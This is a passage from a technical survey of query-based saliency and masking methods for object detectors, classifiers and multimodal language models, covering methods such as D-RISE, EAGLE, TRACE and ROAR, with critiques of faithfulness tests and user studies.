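D-RISE scored best on every measure, but the comparison favours it. The other two methods explained only the detection's class probability, not its position, and the insertion and deletion curves used D-RISE's own similarity score. Even so, the plain gradient had nearly the same area under the deletion curve.

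Detectors sometimes use more than the object itself, contrary to another assumption behind the first two columns. D-RISE often highlighted areas outside the box, such as the ski poles for "skis" and the tap above a sink. The people who labelled the photographs hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use it.

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested whether D-RISE would reveal a fault they had planted. They put a coloured dot at one top corner of every bounding box around a fire hydrant or stop sign, trained YOLOv3 on these images, and then moved the dot. In one image the detector detected a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. In another it classified a hydrant as a bottle, which they attribute to the hydrant's top looking like a bottle top. This test is better evidence than the pointing scores because they knew what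 cue they had added to the training images, but they describe only a few images.

D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector didn't report. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, and D-RISE explained the box the detector should have found. The map highlighted the straps, so the network had responded to part of the backpack without producing a final detection.

This last use depends on the weak proposals that a detector normally discards. A commercial service may return only the final boxes, each with one label and a confidence. We can still compute a cruder score by multiplying the IoU by the confidence when the labels match and using zero when they don't. But the score drops to zero whenever the confidence falls below the service's cutoff, and a missed object scores zero in most masked images.

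### The probability of an answer

A multimodal language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The score can therefore be the probability of a chosen token, given the visible image regions, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer.

The earlier words have to stay the same in every run. If the original caption was "A cat is perched on a banana tree", the score for "banana" is its probability after "A cat is perched on a", even if the masked image would have led the model to write something else.

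Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, use this score in a method called EAGLE. It cuts the image into 64 superpixels and ranks them with a greedy search like the one in *Less is More*. For a set of regions S and a chosen group of tokens, the search maximises

F(S) = Σ p(token with only S visible) + Σ [1 − p(token with S hidden)],

where both sums run over the chosen tokens. The first sum measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity. The user can choose one word, to find the evidence for "cat", or the whole sentence.

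They compared EAGLE with two methods that use gradients, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++. For captions by the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the results were:

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | GPU memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47 GB | 22 s |
| IGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 97 GB | 63 s |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 18 GB | 436 s |

EAGLE took 7 to 20 times as long but needed much less memory, because it never stores the intermediate results that a backward pass requires. Like the other greedy searches, it has an advantage on the insertion curve. Dropping the necessity term barely changed the insertion area (0.698) but worsened the deletion area to 0.525.

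The deletion areas are high partly because a caption contains words like "a" and "of", which the model can predict without the image. EAGLE's deletion area fell to 0.299 when Chen and colleagues kept only the tokens that changed substantially with the whole image hidden. On a set of visual questions, EAGLE's insertion area was 0.782, compared with 0.751 for the better gradient method. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to answers that depend more on reasoning and language than on the picture.

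EAGLE also estimates how much each token depends on the image. It reveals the regions in ranked order and records the token's probability at each step. It then subtracts the lowest of these probabilities from each one and adds up the results to get an influence score. For example, if revealing three regions gives "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, its score is 0 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. If "of" has probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, its score is 0.05.

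The formula is flawed because it takes the minimum only over images with at least one visible region. If the first region is enough to identify the cat, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the influence score would be zero even if the blank image gives 0.05. The formula would then attribute a word that depends heavily on the image to the model's knowledge of language. Including the blank image in the minimum would fix this.

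### Correcting hallucinated objects

Multimodal models sometimes report objects that aren't in the image, an error called object hallucination. POPE tests for it with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and RePOPE is a version with corrected labels. The score is the probability of the answer's first token, "Yes" or "No", so there are no earlier answer words to hold fixed.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly behind a fork. With the head of the fork hidden, the model recognised the spoon.

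Gu and colleagues tested whether one small mask could correct such errors. For each wrong answer, TRACE chose 10 of 64 superpixels, about 16% of the image, and the model answered again with everything else hidden. They compared TRACE with LLaVA-CAM, IGOS++ and greedy search, and counted each of those three as successful if any step along its ranking gave the right answer.

| Method | Masks tried per error | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, errors corrected | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, errors corrected |
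|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | whole ranking | 188 of 270 (69.6%) | 205 of 300 (68.3%) |
| IGOS++ | whole ranking | 196 of 270 (72.6%) | 211 of 300 (70.3%) |
| Greedy search | whole ranking | 268 of 270 (99.3%) | 298 of 300 (99.3%) |
| TRACE | one | 255 of 270 (94.4%) | 288 of 300 (96.0%) |

TRACE needed about 165 model runs per error, compared with 4,100 to 4,200 for greedy search. TRACE took 16 seconds on Qwen and 22 seconds on LLaVA.

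However, the search appears to need the right answer in advance. Chen and colleagues say they assume the error is already known and, when a model wrongly answers "Yes", search for regions that support "No". Gu and colleagues follow the same protocol and describe the test as recovering the corrected answer. In a yes-or-no test, anyone who knows the answer is wrong can correct it without a mask.

The correction rates therefore don't show that TRACE would make a model more accurate in use. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and we run the search on every question, always aiming for the opposite answer. If the search flips 95% of the wrong answers, accuracy improves only if it flips fewer than about 11% of the right ones. It would probably flip more than that when the correct answer is "Yes", since hiding the object is an easy way to get a "No".

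Some of the errors also seem easy to correct. LLaVA-CAM's rankings corrected more than two-thirds of them, despite scoring poorly on the RePOPE insertion test (an area of about 0.37, against 0.77 to 0.81 for greedy search). The correction rates would be easier to interpret with two controls, one that tries to correct the same errors using random sets of 10 superpixels and one that runs TRACE against answers that were already right.

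TRACE can help a developer diagnose a known error. If a model wrongly outputs "snowboard" and masking a surfboard in the image corrects the error, the developer has a plausible cause to test on other photographs of surfboards.

### Masking a named concept in many images

A saliency map covers one image, and a person still has to name what it highlights. Hide and Seek starts with the name. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), Tokas, Nair and colleagues measure how much a concept such as "smiling" affects a model's output, in five steps:

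1. Turn the concept's name into a vector with SigLIP, a separate network that matches images with text.
2. Find the 50 images in a collection that match this vector best.
3. In each image, select the patches whose similarity to the vector is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the image's average. This selects about 7% of the patches.
4. Hide those patches with one of seven fills, choosing the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
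5. Subtract the model's output on the masked image from its output on the original.

For one image, the method gives the necessity of the selected patches. For a collection, it divides the average necessity by the standard deviation, to penalise concepts it can't locate reliably.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also rank a concept with a small average effect above one with a larger average effect. Suppose hiding a tie lowers a probability by 0.4 in half the images and has no effect in the rest. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.2, so the tie scores 1.0. A concept with an average effect of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2.0 and ranks higher. The undivided average is therefore worth checking as well.

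Tokas and colleagues compared the method's rankings with reference values for three classifiers. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the best competing method. On everyday scenes, it was only 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.17 to 0.21. The rankings and the reference values both came from hiding concepts, so the comparison favours a masking method. For the reference values, the concepts were hidden using outlines drawn by people or by segmentation software. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this concern about the comparison and ran a further experiment to address it.

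To score a caption for gender, they added up the probabilities of its male words, such as "he", and subtracted those of its female words. They hid each of 79 kinds of object and measured how this score changed in ten captioning models, including GPT-4o. Ties were among the 20 most male-associated objects in nine models, and toasters in eight. Cakes were among the 20 most female-associated objects in seven models, and hair dryers in six.

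If each model ranked the objects at random, one or two of the 79 would still reach six models in each list by chance. The results for ties and toasters are well beyond chance, but the result for hair dryers is not. The models also weren't independent tests, because they all received the same images with the same patches hidden. Hiding a tie also covers part of the man's shirt, so some of the effect may come from other clothing.

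Tokas and colleagues tested their method on satellite images with PRUE, a model that marks crop fields using one picture from the planting season and one from the harvest. The score was the average probability of "field" over all pixels. Hiding farmland lowered it, while hiding lakes or urban areas raised it. They conclude that PRUE has learned to recognise what isn't cropland, but the score may also have risen because a blurred or uniformly filled lake looks more like a field.

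Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in one picture had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. The paper interprets this to mean that PRUE has learned that such areas change with the seasons. A simpler explanation is that either picture alone provides enough evidence.

Hide and Seek works only for concepts with a location. It can't measure the effect of lighting, because there is no patch to hide.

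### Describing a class without any photographs

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also produces words, but it starts from generated text rather than an existing image. A language model writes a short description, an image generator makes a picture from it, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. The language model then revises the description depending on whether the probability rose or fell. The method returns the five words whose pictures gave the highest probabilities.

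For a classifier trained on photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, UNBOX found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. This reveals a possible bias in the class as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the water affected the prediction for a particular photograph. A researcher could test that by hiding the water in real photographs.

Each step takes about 15 seconds on two large GPUs, so a class can take up to about four hours at the limit of 1,000 steps. The method also needs precise probabilities, because it treats a change of 0.0001 as progress. A service that returned only its top label would give no guidance until a picture happened to produce the target class.

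### When a service returns only a label or text

ReX needs only a label, and RISE can average a crude score of 1 for an unchanged label and 0 for a changed one. However, a label alone doesn't show a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55, because the label stays the same. If nearly every masked image keeps its label, the masks have to hide more of the image, as with the goldfish.

When the output is text, it helps to ask a question with a few fixed answers, such as "Is there a dog? Answer yes or no." If the service returns token probabilities, the probability of "yes" is the score. Tokas and colleagues used word probabilities from models including GPT-4o, so at least one commercial model has provided them for images. Access can differ between models and change over time, so the first query should be a test of whether the service returns probabilities for a request that contains an image.

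Access to token probabilities is not always enough. To score a whole caption, EAGLE needs the model to continue from fixed earlier words, which a chat service may not allow. If the service lists only the most likely tokens, the target token may be missing. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final "yes" depends on the particular reasoning it produced.

If a model doesn't return probabilities, we can estimate them by sending the same masked image several times and counting the answers. When the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, the estimate is typically off by 0.10 with 25 answers and by 0.05 with 100.

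The count also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two answers, so a fall in one answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 becomes a fall from 0.99 to 0.94, about half as large. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so the count is no more informative than a label.

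For the same number of queries, RISE is more accurate when it asks once about each of many masks than when it asks repeatedly about a few, because averaging over masks also averages out the randomness of the answers. Suppose the wheel scores, divided by ten, are the probabilities of "yes": 1.0 with both wheels visible, 0.9 with one and 0 with none. Measuring wheel A's average effect from single answers then takes about 44% more masks than measuring it from exact probabilities. To reach the same accuracy, asking ten times about each mask takes about seven times as many queries as asking once.

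### What a few thousand queries cost

The table assumes that each query takes 2 seconds and costs 0.2 cents. These are round numbers for illustration, and users can scale them to their own service.

| Method | Queries | One at a time | 20 at once | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, exact probabilities | 165 | 6 minutes | under a minute | $0.33 |
| TRACE, 25 answers per mask | 4,125 | 2.3 hours | 7 minutes | $8 |
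| Greedy search, exact probabilities | 4,100 | 2.3 hours | 8 minutes | $8 |
| RISE, 5,000 masks, one answer each | 5,000 | 2.8 hours | 8 minutes | $10 |
| Greedy search, 25 answers per mask | 102,500 | 57 hours | 3 hours | $205 |

Mapping one image is therefore affordable even if the service returns no probabilities, but studying 1,000 images with RISE would cost about $10,000. Limits on queries per minute could matter more than the price.

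TRACE and greedy search need repeated answers because they pick the mask with the highest score, and a noisy score can be the highest by luck. If TRACE tests 160 masks ten times each, and every mask has a true 0.5 probability of a "yes", there is an 82% chance that at least one mask gets nine or ten "yes" answers. Before accepting the winning mask, the user should send it again and judge it only by the new answers.

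## How can one tell whether a saliency map is faithful to the model?

Every method described so far returns a map, even when the map is mostly noise. We can't check the map against the pixels the model used, because we make the map to find those pixels. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They hide the highlighted pixels and measure how the model's score changes, compare the map with the object's outline, alter the model to see whether the map changes, or plant a cue that a correct map should mark.

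### The fill can lower the score by itself

Insertion and deletion curves use a classifier's scores on images in which some pixels have been replaced with filler, and the training data usually contains nothing like these images. When the score falls as pixels are removed, it may be because those pixels were evidence for the class or because the altered image is too unlike the training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because it wasn't trained on images with pixels removed. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held enough information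 to classify most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

Insertion curves have the same problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, adding a few more pixels to a partly restored image raised the probability of "aeroplane" from close to zero to nearly one. The curve attributes the whole rise to those pixels, although they may have done little more than make the picture look normal.

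Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50 classified them. With half of each image black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original class.

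This bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from a ResNet-50's input images, using four different rankings. Three came from LIME, applied to the same ResNet-50, to a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and to a vision transformer. The fourth was random. All four changed the first ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate.

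Other deletion tests have distinguished between methods, so the damage depends on the settings. The shape of the map probably matters too. Deleting scattered pixels creates many more artificial edges than deleting one compact region, so a speckled map could lower the score faster than a compact map of the right object. This may be why the plain gradient nearly matched D-RISE on deletion but did much worse on insertion.

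A simple control is to shift the map sideways, wrapping it around the edge of the image, and run the deletion test again. The shifted map makes holes of nearly the same shape and size in the wrong places. If the model's score falls just as fast, the drop is caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the regions the original map highlighted.

### Dropping patches instead of filling them

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, but a vision transformer processes a list of patches, some of which can be left out. Jain and colleagues removed patches from the input to ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Most of its predictions stayed the same when large parts of the image were missing, and those that changed usually changed to a related class.

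The four-ranking test also worked on ViT-S. Its own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from a second ViT-S with a different random start. The ResNet-50's ranking and the random order had little effect.

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. Retraining made the ResNet-50 much less sensitive to black patches, and the four rankings could then be told apart on it as well. ViT-S hardly changed, which suggests that a shortened list of patches was not an unusual input for it even before retraining.

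Like Transformer Input Sampling, this approach doesn't work with closed services. It also can't test anything smaller than a patch. Some newer transformers, such as Swin, arrange their features in a spatial grid instead of a list, which makes it harder to leave patches out. Each remaining patch still carries its position, so the network could in principle recognise the outline of the missing region.

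### How the fill changes the ranking

Researchers who can't drop patches have to choose a fill, and that choice can determine which regions look important. Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random ones did. With dropped patches, the explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because there was no colour to vary, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were accurate. Brunke and colleagues' bird is another example of the fill's effect, since its left wing or its feet stood out depending on the fill.

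One cause is that a fill can resemble what it hides. LIME, for example, fills a region with the region's average colour, which barely changes a plain red stop sign. Similarly, a black fill barely changes a black tyre, so the tyre will look less important than a white wheel.

Black isn't neutral for the model either. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, fed a completely black image to the object detector DETR, and it still produced boxes and class scores. They recommend keeping black as the reference image but subtracting the model's output for it, g(∅), from every output instead of assuming that g(∅) is zero.

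A generative network can supply a more natural fill. *GANMEX* (2020) explains why a classifier chose one class over another by replacing pixels with those of a generated image from the other class. In its retraining test, generated fills did better than zeros, and occlusion with a generated fill did best. Phang and colleagues added a blur and two inpainting networks, which paint in missing areas, to their masking method, but none of the three clearly improved how well the masks located objects. One of the inpainting networks did improve a score based partly on the classifier's confidence.

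Realistic fills can also mislead. If a generator is given an image of a bicycle with one wheel hidden, it may paint the wheel back in, and hiding the wheel will then seem to have no effect.

The fill can also favour one method over another. If RISE makes its map with a grey fill and the deletion test also uses grey, the map includes any accidental effects of grey on the score, and these improve its test result relative to a method that used blur. Running the test with two fills, including at least one that none of the methods used, makes the comparison fairer.

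### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour. Repeat this for the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

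The new networks are trained on images that contain the fill, so the fill no longer makes test images unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 gradient-based methods and variants on three sets of photographs. Three common methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking at every level of pixel removal, and no better than a simple edge detector that does not use the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

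They also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but the results barely differed between methods. When most of the image is redundant, almost any selection of pixels is enough to train a fairly good classifier.

ROAR requires too much computation to be practical for most query-based methods. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. They did not test masking methods, which would have required further computation to make the maps. Making RISE maps for all 1.33 million ImageNet photographs, with 8,000 masks each, would take more than 10 billion runs of the model.

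A more basic problem with ROAR is that the retrained networks are not the network the map explains. *GANMEX* makes this objection, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, and a saliency map correctly highlights the grass. ROAR replaces the grass with grey and trains a new network, which learns to recognise cows by their shape. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct map gets a bad score.

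Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this flaw. They made artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. They considered this drop misleading because it made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

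But by their formula, all 16 inputs also contain a shared random disturbance. The model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The best linear model therefore gives the uninformative inputs real weight, and removing them damages it. The retrained model needs only the four informative inputs, because it can combine them to cancel the disturbance. ROAR correctly identified the inputs the task requires, while the test without retraining came closer to identifying the inputs the original model used.

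A result from Phang and colleagues fits this reading. They applied ROAR to two masking networks, one trained for a single fixed classifier and the other alongside a changing set of classifiers. The second did better on ROAR, even though they warn that this kind of network may be inadequate for interpreting a particular classifier.

Redundant evidence is also a problem, because accuracy may not fall until all of it is removed. Hooker and colleagues recognise this and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when more of the image is removed.

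ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps made its result about as good as theirs, although smoothing adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this as a persistent bias towards blurred maps.

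The shape of a hole can also reveal the class. If a map marks an aeroplane perfectly, ROAR leaves an aeroplane-shaped grey hole, and a new network can learn to recognise that shape.

### When the method and the test optimise the same thing

Greedy search chooses regions by nearly the same scores that the insertion area averages, so it has a built-in advantage over RISE on insertion and will nearly always score higher. TRACE raised the insertion area of greedy search on CLIP, which shows that it found better starting sets, but not that the network relies on those sets when given the whole photograph.

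Phang and colleagues trained one of their masking networks only to keep the class recognisable from the visible region. This network did best on a metric that rewards small regions from which the classifier can still recognise the class. They attribute this to the similarity between the training objective and the metric.

A region shown alone on a plain canvas can score high because the model misclassifies its shape as an object, as Petsiuk and colleagues noticed with balloons. If a rounded piece of field scores 0.9 for "balloon" on grey, a search for sufficient regions may choose it first, even if hiding it in the original photograph doesn't change the score. The more regions a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores high by accident.

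Deletion measures necessity, so it would show that the piece of field is not necessary. But EAGLE and the search in *Less is More* optimise both sufficiency and necessity, so neither the insertion curve nor the deletion curve is independent evidence for them. Changing the fill that replaces the hidden pixels is a better test. If a region scores 0.9 on grey and 0.1 on a blurred background, the grey was probably part of the reason for the high score.

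The regions a search finds are still sufficient under the fill it used. The circularity matters only when someone uses the area under the insertion curve to claim that one method describes the model better than another.

Another way to avoid it is to test whether a map predicts the effects of new masks that were not used to make it. Faithfulness correlation does this by hiding random sets of pixels, adding up the importance the map gives each set, and correlating these sums with the falls in the score. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, calculated it for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The averages for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the benchmark found no consistent difference between methods.

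The settings probably explain much of this failure. The benchmark used only 20 random sets of pixels per image, and a correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√19, or 0.23. The scores for individual images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance would produce. Each set also had only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and hiding so little rarely changes a prediction. Using more masks that each hide a larger region might work better.

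### Pointing at the object is not the same as explaining the model

In the August 2026 benchmark's version of the pointing game, the boxes around the objects covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point fell inside the box 61% of the time.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
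| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM (uses gradients) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The last three networks are transformers of different designs. RISE scores 0.73 on ViT-B/16, which is only 31% of the way from a random point's score to a perfect score. Occlusion falls from 87% of that distance on ResNet-50 to 38% on ViT-B/16, and LIME falls from 85% to 67%. This may be because transformers keep their predictions when part of the image is missing, as Jain and colleagues found. Hiding one square then changes the model's output very little, and small accidental effects can determine where the map peaks.

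Most of the objects are near the centre, so a map that always peaked in the middle of the image would do very well without querying the model.

The ranking of the methods also changes from network to network. In the pointing game, the rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that ranks first on a convolutional network may therefore do badly on a transformer. But the networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark doesn't show that design alone causes the changes in ranking.

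A stricter test measures what share of a map's total importance lies inside the object's exact outline. A map with the same value everywhere would score 0.18. Grad-CAM on MaxViT-S, which had a perfect 1.00 on the less strict test, scored 0.60 on this one, the highest of any method on any network. The benchmark applied this test only to gradient and Grad-CAM methods, leaving out occlusion, RISE and LIME because masking methods take so much computation.

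RISE would probably do badly because its maps are nearly flat. The benchmark also measured how concentrated each map was, and RISE scored only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 means the same value everywhere. If this scale is an ordinary Gini coefficient, a map that flat can place at most about 22% of its total inside outlines that cover 18% of the image. Much of the flatness may come from the offset in RISE's formula, so subtracting the mean score first could change the result a lot.

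A saliency map should not match the object's outline if the network uses something else to recognise the object. Li and colleagues looked for such cases by searching for photographs in which the network was confident, the insertion area was high, and the map's peak missed the object, which the pointing game counts as a failure. They found a ResNet-50 that recognised people by the horse or motorbike beside them, and another that recognised tennis rackets by the court. The first network also detected a person in a photograph that contained only a motorbike, which supports this explanation.

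### Stability under small changes

If two photographs look the same and the model treats them the same way, their maps should be similar. The August 2026 benchmark added slight noise to each image three times and recorded the largest change in the map. On ResNet-50, this change averaged 0.33 for RISE, 0.94 for occlusion and 1.31 for LIME, where lower is better. The difference between RISE and LIME was larger on ViT-B/16, where RISE averaged 0.19 and LIME 1.68.

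LIME has an extra source of instability because slight noise can move the superpixel boundaries. RISE's stability may come partly from its nearly uniform maps, which have little in them that can change. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all the layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were so spread out that their peaks fell inside the object's box about as often as a random point would.

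A stability test can give reason to reject a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful, because even a blank map would be perfectly stable. Li and colleagues found that RISE and occlusion were among the most stable methods for small changes, but the ranking shifted as they added more noise.

### Does the map change when the model does?

Some maps look convincing because they trace the edges in the photograph, which they would do for any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned. The paper randomizes all the weights at once, one layer after another, and single layers with the rest unchanged. A second check compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

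The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Li and colleagues found a related fault in guided backpropagation. Its maps for a network's most likely and least likely classes were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was −0.10 for occlusion and −0.24 for RISE.

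Methods that use only queries should pass the randomisation check easily, because their only information about the model is its outputs. A network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every masked image, so an occlusion map becomes almost blank and a RISE map shows mainly sampling noise. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a simple network, and every method it compared passed.

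Passing this check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights to generate a random picture would pass. So would a map with its signs reversed, or one that mainly shows how the network reacts to grey squares, because that reaction also changes with the weights. The check can expose software faults, such as one that makes the map depend more on the segmentation than on the scores. For LIME, comparing the coefficients is best, because the superpixel boundaries in the pictures stay the same whatever the model does.

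Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If each photograph shows one object on a plain background, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object. The paper instead used images of several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the random network's maps.

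Jain and colleagues' four rankings are a more demanding version of this idea. They replace the random network with another trained network, so a map has to describe the network it was made for better than it describes a similar one.

### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers can also build images in which they know what should matter. *FunnyBirds* (2023) is a collection of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can redraw the bird without one of them. A researcher can therefore measure how much the network depends on the beak without putting a grey patch over it, and compare that measurement with the map.

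Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter, just as covering one wheel at a time can. If the network can identify a bird species from either the beak or the tail, only removing both would show that they matter.

Li and colleagues instead used images made by pasting an object into a scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene in the same images. The object should matter much more to the first network than to the second, and a faithful map should show that difference. They extended an existing collection of such images from 10 objects and 10 scenes to 53 objects and 100 scenes. On the larger collection, Grad-CAM did worse on one of the measures than other researchers had reported for the smaller collection. Li and colleagues conclude that rankings of saliency methods on artificial images may not carry over to other data.

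A planted cue provides ground truth only if the network uses it. In Petsiuk and colleagues' test of D-RISE, the detector could use the coloured dots, but it could also use the fire hydrant itself. Jain and colleagues mention a stricter approach, modifying a dataset so that a network can perform well only by relying on features the researchers know. For example, researchers could shuffle the labels of all the photographs and then stamp a different coloured dot on each image according to its new label. Only the dot predicts the label, so a network that does better than chance on new images must be using it, and a map that highlights anything else is wrong.

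Neurons in convolutional networks provide a partial ground truth without a special dataset. In the second pooling layer of Zhou and colleagues' networks, a neuron's value at one position can depend only on a window 67 pixels wide. If the score is that single value, an occlusion map must be exactly zero wherever the occluding square lies entirely outside the window. A RISE map should be flat there, apart from a border of up to two mask cells, and any remaining variation is sampling noise. If the position is near a corner, most of the image lies outside the window and can be used for this check. The size of the noise shows how large a difference inside the window must be to be distinguishable from noise.

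## Do saliency maps help people find a model's faults?

Faithfulness tests compare a map with the model, but they don't measure whether a person learns anything useful from the map. Researchers have studied whether maps help people predict what a model will do, find a fault that the researchers planted, or find a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. (A shortcut is a feature that occurs alongside the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as snow behind a wolf.) Maps have helped most when the location alone is enough to reveal the fault.

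### Predicting a model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups had saliency maps while studying, but nobody had them while predicting. One control group had no maps, and another had maps of eye-catching areas, made by an algorithm that didn't use the classifier.

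There were three tasks, with about 240 people in each and 30 in each group. The husky-or-wolf classifier relied on the background instead of the animal. A second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third task used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. Averaging the three sessions gives these accuracies:

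| Maps while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Occlusion was the only gradient-free method in the study. It helped significantly with huskies and wolves, as did Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Its gain on leaves wasn't significant, but it scored less than a point below integrated gradients, which did have a significant gain. No method helped with the foxes.

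Colin and colleagues attribute this to maps showing where the evidence is but not what it is. A person can guess the rule if the map keeps marking snow, but if it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the person still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would help.

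### Deciding whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject ResNet-34's labels for photographs. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence, and some groups also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network misclassify them.

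| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence high. It tests masked images but normally finds the mask by gradient descent, so the study included no explanation method that uses queries alone. On dog breeds, its maps made people significantly less accurate. Since two-thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

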